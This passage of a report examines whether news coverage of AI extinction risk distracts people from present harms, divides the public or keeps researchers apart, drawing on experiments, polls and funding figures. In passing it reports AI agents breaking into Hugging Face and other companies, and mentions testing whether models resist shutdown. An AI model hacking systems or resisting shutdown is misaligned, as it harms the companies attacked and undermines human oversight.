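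Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about existential risk, with the opening text of each article. Another read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

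Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, or how likely it was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of the problem occurring within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it occurred. They used all three measures in Study 3.

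The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Existential risks: capability | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
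| Immediate risks: capability | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate risks: impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The first figure means that people who read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause it 0.28 points higher, on average, than people who read nothing. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 of every 100 readers raised their rating by one point, say from "3" to "4", and the rest kept theirs the same.

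A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 27 hypotheses for Study 2 alone, so they could have expected one or two results below 0.05 by chance even if none of the headlines had an effect. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

The extinction headlines made existential risk seem more plausible but did not consistently make present harms seem less plausible. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures for immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the +0.18 in Study 1 is clearly more than chance.

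### The result that pointed the other way

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. Critics of doomsday coverage fear this effect. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is unimportant. On its own, this result would be tentative evidence of distraction.

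Study 3 did not reproduce this result. It estimated a rise of 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.29, based on the unadjusted p-value of 0.45. The true effect for those participants could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Study 3 also measured opinions better, because each participant rated every statement about immediate risks, whereas participants in Study 2 each rated only one, chosen at random.

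Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, because half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was. A real effect confined to Britain would therefore not have appeared in Study 3. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, which could easily be chance. A small distracting effect on perceived impact is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The impact question may also be too blunt to detect much. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. They more likely gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious than judged the end of humanity to be roughly as significant as biased software or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that the public is more concerned about immediate risks therefore depends on the capability and likelihood ratings, where immediate risks scored clearly higher.

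### What the headlines could not test

Participants saw the headlines once and answered immediately. Years of such coverage might gradually reduce interest in present harms, or the effect of a single exposure might disappear by the next day. Participants had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. The rewritten headlines were also more uniform than real news, where a frightening story may come with a photograph, a famous name and angry comments.

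Whether a study finds that reading about extinction lowers concern about present harms can depend on what its control group reads. Suppose a reader would rate the seriousness of biased hiring at 6 after reading nothing, 7 after reading an article about it, and 6 after reading an article about extinction. Comparing the extinction article with no article shows no effect. But if her newspaper ran the extinction article *instead of* the one about hiring, her rating would be 6 rather than 7. Critics who say that doomsday stories displace better ones are making this second comparison, which a study cannot test if its control group reads nothing. A fairer test would give some people a mix of articles and others the same mix with a few of the articles on present harms replaced by articles on extinction.

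None of the three measures covers how worried people are or what they want governments to do first. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. A survey of readers also cannot measure how editors choose front-page stories or how foundations spend their money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that talk of distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones. This cautious conclusion is better supported than the unqualified claim in the paper's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract".

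### Other experiments on stories about AI

Longer texts can have larger effects. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed people one sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", among other dangers, and 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such message. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed some 3,000 Americans using mock news articles of about 400 words. The negative article lowered expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by an average of 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the positive article raised them by 0.40.

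The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced people's faith that science can solve problems. The article was mostly about everyday harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment did not test the distraction hypothesis. The estimated effects may also be somewhat too large, because Palm and colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article but could not remove similarly impatient people from the control group, which had no article to read.

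*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that did use texts about catastrophe. In it, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe.

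Readers' views on who is responsible when AI causes harm hardly changed. Critics of doomsday coverage fear that it leads people to hold companies less responsible, but the data fitted no change in readers' views of developers' responsibility about three times better than a change. Readers' beliefs about whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers did not change either. The evidence is modest because the study had only 97 readers and no separate control group. The packet also mixed catastrophe with other harms, so it is impossible to tell which part changed people's minds.

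The main part of Hou and colleagues' experiment is relevant to Ball's complaint that the phrase "gone rogue" shifts blame from OpenAI to its product. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the articles described the software in human terms, with phrases like "how they think", and half avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to whom readers held responsible. Ball could reply that explanatory articles are a poor test of how readers respond to a dramatic report of a break-in.

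Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied how opinions about one harm spread to others. They showed Americans a short text about AI's electricity use or about its potential to save energy in buildings, while a control group saw neither. All 2,142 participants rated AI's effects from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

The text about electricity use lowered the rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It also lowered the rating of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it did not discuss humanity's future. Ratings of AI's effect on people's own lives and work fell by about 6 points each, but those two results depended on how Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. Whether the text cited a scientist or a news report made almost no difference.

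Reading about one present harm made people more pessimistic about AI as a whole. If worries displaced one another, one would expect the opposite. The good news about buildings did not affect overall views of AI in the same way, perhaps because it concerned one narrow use of AI while the bad news concerned AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and nobody saw both texts, so their experiment cannot show which text has more influence on someone who reads both.

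### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have tested a similar idea outside AI, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can only worry so much, so a new threat reduces their worry about old ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test this with a larger new threat than any experiment could create.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Worry about the two tended to rise together, only partly because people saw them as connected. They concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but that the evidence for worry being finite is limited.

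A British study, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), came to much the same result. It surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Participants rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. But the researchers also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that people were tweeting less about climate change, according to the British Psychological Society.

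If AI works the same way, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about what people believe while the critics are right about what people talk about. Concern that people don't express may have little influence on politicians. But the comparison is imperfect, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate issues, whereas extinction and biased hiring are both about AI. Concern about one danger of AI could spread more easily to another. The two dangers could also compete more directly for news coverage if editors treat both as "the AI story" and want only one a day.

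### Competition for news space

In Zhu's theory of agenda-setting, issues compete because the public agenda has limited room. When he wrote, an American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for seven or eight. He thought extra channels and newsletters increased the volume of news without increasing the number of issues an audience could follow.

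Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and opinion polls from 1990 and 1991. News about either the war or the deficit reduced concern about the other but increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed the increase to reporters often speculating about economic damage when they covered the war or the deficit.

The recession result suggests that extinction stories could raise or lower concern about present harms, depending on what reporters include. Readers might become more interested in discrimination and privacy if reporters covering a researcher's resignation also discuss who inspects AI companies, but probably not if they only ask for the researcher's p(doom).

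Some of the competition Zhu found was unavoidable because the polls asked for the most important problem facing the country. When more people name the war, fewer can name the deficit, even if nobody has become less concerned about it. His results therefore measure how people ranked issues, not how concerned they were. The same is true of much research on the public agenda, including the later work in City University of Hong Kong's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), which reports that competition between issues was more common than cooperation or coexistence over 60 years of American opinion.

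Aspects of a single subject can also compete for attention. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park studied four months of online news, blogs and Twitter after the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea and found that attention to one aspect of the story displaced attention to another. This is a closer parallel to AI, where extinction and discrimination are two parts of one story.

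The content analyses of AI coverage cannot show whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms, because they report shares for whole periods. Researchers would need weekly counts to see whether articles about bias and privacy become rarer when extinction is in the news and return afterwards. The wave of warnings in September 2026 would make a good test, since it began suddenly and for reasons unrelated to any change in present harms. Large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still "relatively small", according to Anthis and colleagues.

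### Money and policy

The early evidence on money comes mainly from a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the AI safety side. He looked at what happened after extinction risk became prominent in the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his review when they argue that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady.

Google searches for well-known AI ethicists and their organisations mostly held steady or increased. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright tended to fall, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise. For most other topics, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weak because ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, and that rise in interest could hide some distraction from present harms.

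Grants had not fallen either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so August 2023 was too early to see the full effect of that spring's news.

Later figures show a similar pattern. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI affects work, education, democracy and culture (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Open Philanthropy had spent close to that amount by 2023 on recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risk.

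Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, lists awards that amount to less than 4% of the total promised. One gives the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists report on AI. Some Humanity AI members also make related grants of their own, such as the $10 million in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

The figures don't show what the foundations would have done if extinction had never been in the news. They might have given even more to work on present harms, or less because fewer people would have been talking about AI. The figures do rule out the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which funding for work on present harms disappears once extinction gets widespread attention.

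The evidence on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of public interest in extinction, also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

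Swoboda and colleagues defend that emphasis by comparing the summit with climate conferences, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. This division of work is reasonable as long as someone else deals with present harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues doubt that this happens. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that individual readers are not distracted from present harms, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators.

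### Why worries usually add up, and when they compete

Worries about AI may reinforce one another. Someone who reads that companies cannot reliably control their most advanced systems has a new reason to doubt what those companies say about their hiring software. The readers of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet lost some of their confidence in safety testing, which gives them reason to want better checks for discrimination as well as for dangerous capabilities.

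Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who objects to basing policy on extinction estimates, said when Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in April 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought events had not supported it, either as a claim about individual opinions or as a claim about the groups that lobby governments. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's executive order, even though they were generally reluctant to work together. His view carries some weight because he had previously accepted the distraction argument.

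However, concern does not automatically lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They recommend talking about harms closer to people's lives. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have experience of what motivates people, but they also have a strategy to promote. If they are right, even campaigners who mainly fear extinction would do well to talk about present harms.

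Concern about extinction can take resources away from present harms when those resources are fixed. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors, all of whom check hiring and lending software for discrimination. If newspaper articles about extinction lead the head of the agency to reassign five of them to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, a quarter fewer inspectors will check for discrimination, even if everyone remains just as concerned about it. If the same articles instead make voters afraid of extinction, and the legislature pays for five extra inspectors as a result, the original 20 can all keep checking for discrimination.

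Competition is also more likely when the remedies differ. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data. This may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but someone worried about extinction may expect it to do nothing to stop a capable system from pursuing the wrong goal. A developer with one team to spare before a release has to choose between cleaning the data and testing whether the model resists being shut down.

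## Whether coverage divides the public

In September 2026, warnings about extinction reached far more people than any survey experiment had. Polls over the following weeks found that most Americans, in both parties, were uneasy about AI. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, but liberals are now much more likely to worry about it. This is evidence of ideological sorting, but some of it may have happened before September, and the polls cannot show that news coverage caused it.

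### How the story spread

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his first post, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon had also given the *Wall Street Journal* an interview, so a newspaper story appeared at about the same time as the posts.

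PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported 70 million views by the next day, and paddo reported 169 million by 13 September. These figures overstate the number of viewers, since X can count the same person several times. Even so, earlier warnings spread much less. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million views in two days.

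Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who interviewed Coxon, told PBS that this warning drew public attention because Coxon was leaving the industry and because AI systems had recently hacked other companies. Coxon's colleagues also backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

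Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade shocked many people, but similar numbers had circulated among researchers for years. Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates differ in what they measure. Amodei's covers bad outcomes in general. Axios describes Hinton's range as the odds of extinction, while Lichtenberg describes it as the odds of catastrophe.

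Axios explained that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". Outsiders heard a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Harari and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023, but this estimate came from someone responsible for safety at a leading AI company.

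### The networks, their critics and the president

By Monday 14 September, the heads of rival AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and television was covering the story. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" According to Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), she asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried people should be, and he replied, "Extremely worried."

That evening ABC, NBC and CBS all covered the story prominently. Bonilla, of the conservative site NewsBusters, accused ABC and NBC of spreading panic but thought CBS had "allowed viewers to decide for themselves". This is one critic's judgement, not a content analysis, but it gets some support from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), an article about the network's own poll later that week. The article began by saying that Americans understood AI could be used for good or bad, and its headline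 said they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

If Bonilla was right, the more frightening version probably had the larger audience. Mediaite's *ABC Dominates Night News Ratings While CBS Pulls in Third* (2026) reported that ABC's evening newscast averaged 8.7 million viewers in the first quarter of the year. NewsBusters soon criticized CBS too. On 30 September, *We Are DOOMED* (Houck, 2026) accused both networks of melting down because a White House summit on AI had produced no new regulations.

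The Fox News column criticized the networks for offering "Forecasts, not facts". In the NewsBusters article *‘I Don’t Do Alarmism’ Lawrence O’Donnell Claims as He Bashes A.I*, Posada (2026) called fear of AI "the new version of the climate change scare". Climate change already divides Americans by party, so this comparison gives conservatives who distrust climate warnings a reason to distrust warnings about AI. But conservatives were not alone in thinking the coverage hysterical. Bode, who wants stronger regulators, wrote that the industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate".

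On 15 September, ABC's David Muir reported that President Trump had also rejected the warnings, calling the threat a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "high-IQ president". Muir contrasted Trump's position with that of three rival AI companies, which agreed it was time to slow down. Muir also attributed the figure of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher", but it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

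Trump's response made the story partly partisan, but not all Republicans followed him. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

### Three versions of the same event

Entman's four functions show how differently journalists could present the same warnings.

| Function | Axios article | PBS interview | Fox News column |
|---|---|---|---|
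| Problem | Companies are building a technology that their own researchers think could kill everyone | AI could escape human control, and no federal law prevents it | Television news is frightening viewers with predictions |
| Cause | AI is advancing quickly and nobody has a plan for controlling it | Companies are competing with each other and with China | Broadcasters prefer dark forecasts to facts |
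| Moral judgement | Almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug | The warning deserves attention because Coxon has nothing obvious to gain | The networks are sensational |
| Remedy | None of its own, though it mentions a proposed ban on superintelligence | Government action, ideally including an agreement with China, that does not stifle innovation | Report what has happened |

Axios and PBS covered Coxon's resignation as AI news, while the Fox News column focused on television's reaction to it. Someone who read only the column would learn that other journalists were exaggerating, but would get little help in judging whether Coxon was right. PBS gave more space than Axios to doubts about motives. Ramkumar explained that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and influence regulation. He then pointed out that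 Coxon had left the company.

In both the Axios and PBS coverage, the main dispute was between people who took the warnings seriously and people who suspected hype. Neither outlet told the two-camp story. Axios mentioned jobs, power bills and data centres, but only as reasons Americans were already turning against AI, and nobody in the PBS interview argued that biased hiring mattered more than extinction. If this coverage divided the public, it was more likely to do so over whether to believe the warnings than over which harm mattered more.

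### What people told pollsters

Between them, the autumn polls found widespread concern:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".
- Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 8 October in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties.
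- Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from November, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive opinions in every one.

The 73% may not be a response to the September warnings, since pollsters had found a similar figure three years earlier. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported in August 2023 that 76% of registered voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

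The wording of a survey question makes a large difference. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the figure was 43%. Many people evidently think AI could threaten humanity but do not worry much that it will end the human race.

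Headlines can blur the difference between thinking a disaster is possible and being terrified of it. Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity.

Some people also hold these opinions lightly. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, up to about a fifth of people choose it. Pollsters who don't offer that option may get firm-sounding answers from people who have barely thought about the subject.

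Even after three weeks of news about extinction, more people were concerned about humans misusing AI than about rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

### More worried or more divided

A rise in concern can make the public less divided. If a share *p* of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance is 50% when half the public is concerned and 39% when 73% are.

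A national total also doesn't show how concern differs between parties. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no one else. If 73% of each party is concerned, the total is 73% and there is no partisan gap. If all the Democrats and 46% of the Republicans are concerned, the total is still 73%, but the gap is 54 percentage points.

To find out whether September divided the parties, pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after, and compared the answers by party. Quinnipiac partly met this standard by repeatedly asking whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up from 44% a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%.

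A change of two points could easily be chance in surveys of this size, so the answers to this question are not evidence that the September warnings made Americans more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. But the parties could have moved apart while the total barely changed. If the parties were equally large, a rise of eight points among Democrats and a fall of twelve among Republicans would also lower the total by two. People could also have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to affect their daily lives any differently.

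Most of the increase in general concern about AI had happened by 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying "more concerned" rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has hardly changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

### Liberals, conservatives and the parties

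YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the strongest evidence of sorting. Other figures come from the 2023 poll in The Hill, a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), and two more YouGov polls, one on technology in general and one in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Opinion | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
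|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | 75% | 78% |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| Earlier in 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
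| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points in three years, while conservatives' hardly changed. Liberals had been three points less concerned than conservatives and are now 17 points more concerned. In Fiorina's terms this is sorting, because ideology now helps predict a person's opinion on extinction, which it hardly did in 2023.

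The sorting is far from complete. A randomly chosen liberal and a randomly chosen conservative had about a 49% chance of disagreeing on whether they were concerned in 2023, and a 51% chance in 2026. The chance would be 100% if every liberal were concerned and no conservative were. Nearly four in ten liberals still do not report concern, and more than four in ten conservatives do.

The Wisconsin figures from July include people who thought AI only somewhat risky, while the September figures count only those who called the risks very serious. The table therefore doesn't establish that the parties agreed in July and split in September. Suppose another 32% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans in the September poll had called the risks somewhat serious. Then 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans would have seen at least a somewhat serious risk, almost exactly as in July. The two polls could describe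 the same public, in which both parties are worried but Democrats are more intensely worried.

Opinion on what to do about AI looks less partisan. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a 2026 survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* contrasts the tiny partisan gap on this question with gaps of 65 to 76 points on other issues. In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, a share that must include many Republicans.

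Liberals may have become more worried because of the news they follow, but the earlier content analyses complicate this explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. If audiences simply absorbed what their outlets covered, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals.

Political leaders are another possible cause. People often take their side's position from politicians they trust, and liberals may be more suspicious of AI companies when a Republican president supports rapid development. Trump's "hoax" remark could have strengthened this effect, but it cannot explain the nine-point gap on technology in general, which YouGov found before he made the remark. Even if leaders' opinions matter most, reporters helped spread them, though the same remarks also reached people directly on social media.

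### Experts and everyone else

The gap between experts and the public is larger than the gap between the political parties. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts, whom Pew found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI in daily life, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned.

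Despite the experts' optimism, they and the public shared some important concerns. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, and more than half worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

The public has become no more hopeful since. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, and Landymore reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that 16% expected it to have a positive impact. That survey covered only the public, so it cannot show whether experts have changed their minds. Some of the people who know AI best, such as Hubinger and Coxon, are also among the most frightened of it.

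People in the technology industry may be about as worried about extinction as everyone else. In YouGov's survey on technology, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Most people in the industry are not AI researchers, but this result is not evidence that working near the technology makes people feel safe.

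People with more experience of AI have tended to worry more. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all respondents were concerned, as were 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Using AI may make its power more believable, or people who are already worried may read more about it. People's ratings of their own knowledge are also unreliable.

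Occupation and income explain the gap between experts and the public over AI's benefits better than media coverage does. Experts often earn a living from AI, while many other people expect it to threaten theirs, a worry they can have without reading about extinction. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A year earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people with higher incomes as a benefit.

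Part of the gap between Pew's experts and the public also reflects gender, since most AI experts are men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Even so, the female experts were about twice as likely as the general public to expect this.

The contribution of news use is harder to determine. In a study of Americans' worries about AI in October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that demographics explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern, and that political alignment had no significant effect. News use could account for much of the rest, but so could personality, personal experience and careless answers. To isolate the effect of news use, researchers would have to record each person's news use, occupation, income and experience with AI, then compare people who differed in only one of these.

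Comparisons between countries also don't show whether coverage shapes public opinion. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This partly matches Piper and Pearman's finding that North American news about AI was more negative than news in China and India. But journalists in China and India may be reflecting their readers' optimism about technology rather than causing it.

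### Separating the coverage from the event

Even a perfect before-and-after poll would not isolate the effect of the September coverage, because so much else happened around the same time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September, Coxon resigned, executives called for a slowdown and the president rejected the warnings, all within about a week. Any of these events could have made a person more worried, regardless of the tone of the evening news.

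Many people were already receptive to bad news about AI. Lichtenberg cites research showing that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried that electricity rates would rise. Gallup (2026) had found that Americans, especially young adults, were becoming more negative about AI. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults in the Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

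The reaction to an event can become news. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a belief more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more. Reporters covered Coxon's post partly because millions had seen it, and their stories sent more people to it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning is true.

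Comparing the audiences of different newscasts would remove some of these problems. Suppose a pollster interviewed the same people in August and October, and the share worried about extinction rose from 50% to 62% among ABC viewers and from 48% to 56% among CBS viewers. Both groups lived through the same events, so the extra four points among ABC viewers might be due to ABC's more alarming reports. But the comparison would measure only the difference in effect between two styles of coverage, not the effect of coverage as a whole. Viewers also choose their newscasts, and people who prefer ABC might have reacted more strongly to the same report.

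Researchers could deal with that last problem by randomly assigning people to watch ABC's or CBS's report. But they would need people who had not yet heard the news, and by 14 September such people would have been hard to find.

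## Whether coverage keeps researchers divided

AI researchers know far more about the technology than most television viewers do, but they may know little about colleagues in another field beyond what they see in the news. Journalists did not split AI safety from AI ethics, since the two began separately. Coverage could still keep them apart. The self-fulfilling prophecy that Bristow and colleagues warn about would need a process something like this:

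1. Reporters look for researchers who disagree and present them as representatives of two groups.
2. Other researchers learn about the opposite group from these stories.
3. The people quoted answer one another in public, which makes it harder for either to give way.
4. Funders and officials adopt the two labels when they hand out money and invitations.
5. Newcomers find two ready-made groups and join one.

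Some of the newcomers later become the opposed sources for another reporter, and the cycle begins again. Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is less likely. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about 17% of the time. The first three, which might be enough to keep an existing quarrel going, would happen about 34% of the time.

The dispute over the March 2023 pause letter is a good case to trace through these steps, because anyone can compare the letter and the reply with the headlines about them.

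### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, to automate away every job, to develop minds that might replace humanity, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two questions concern extinction or loss of control. A footnote cited 12 works as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They compared language models to parrots because the models repeat human language without understanding it.

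Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, three days after the letter appeared, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

| Question | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should people be able to tell what AI has made? | Yes, through watermarks and records of origin | Yes, as the 2021 paper had proposed |
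| Who should answer for harm? | Wants legal liability for harm caused by AI | Wants companies to answer for what their products produce |
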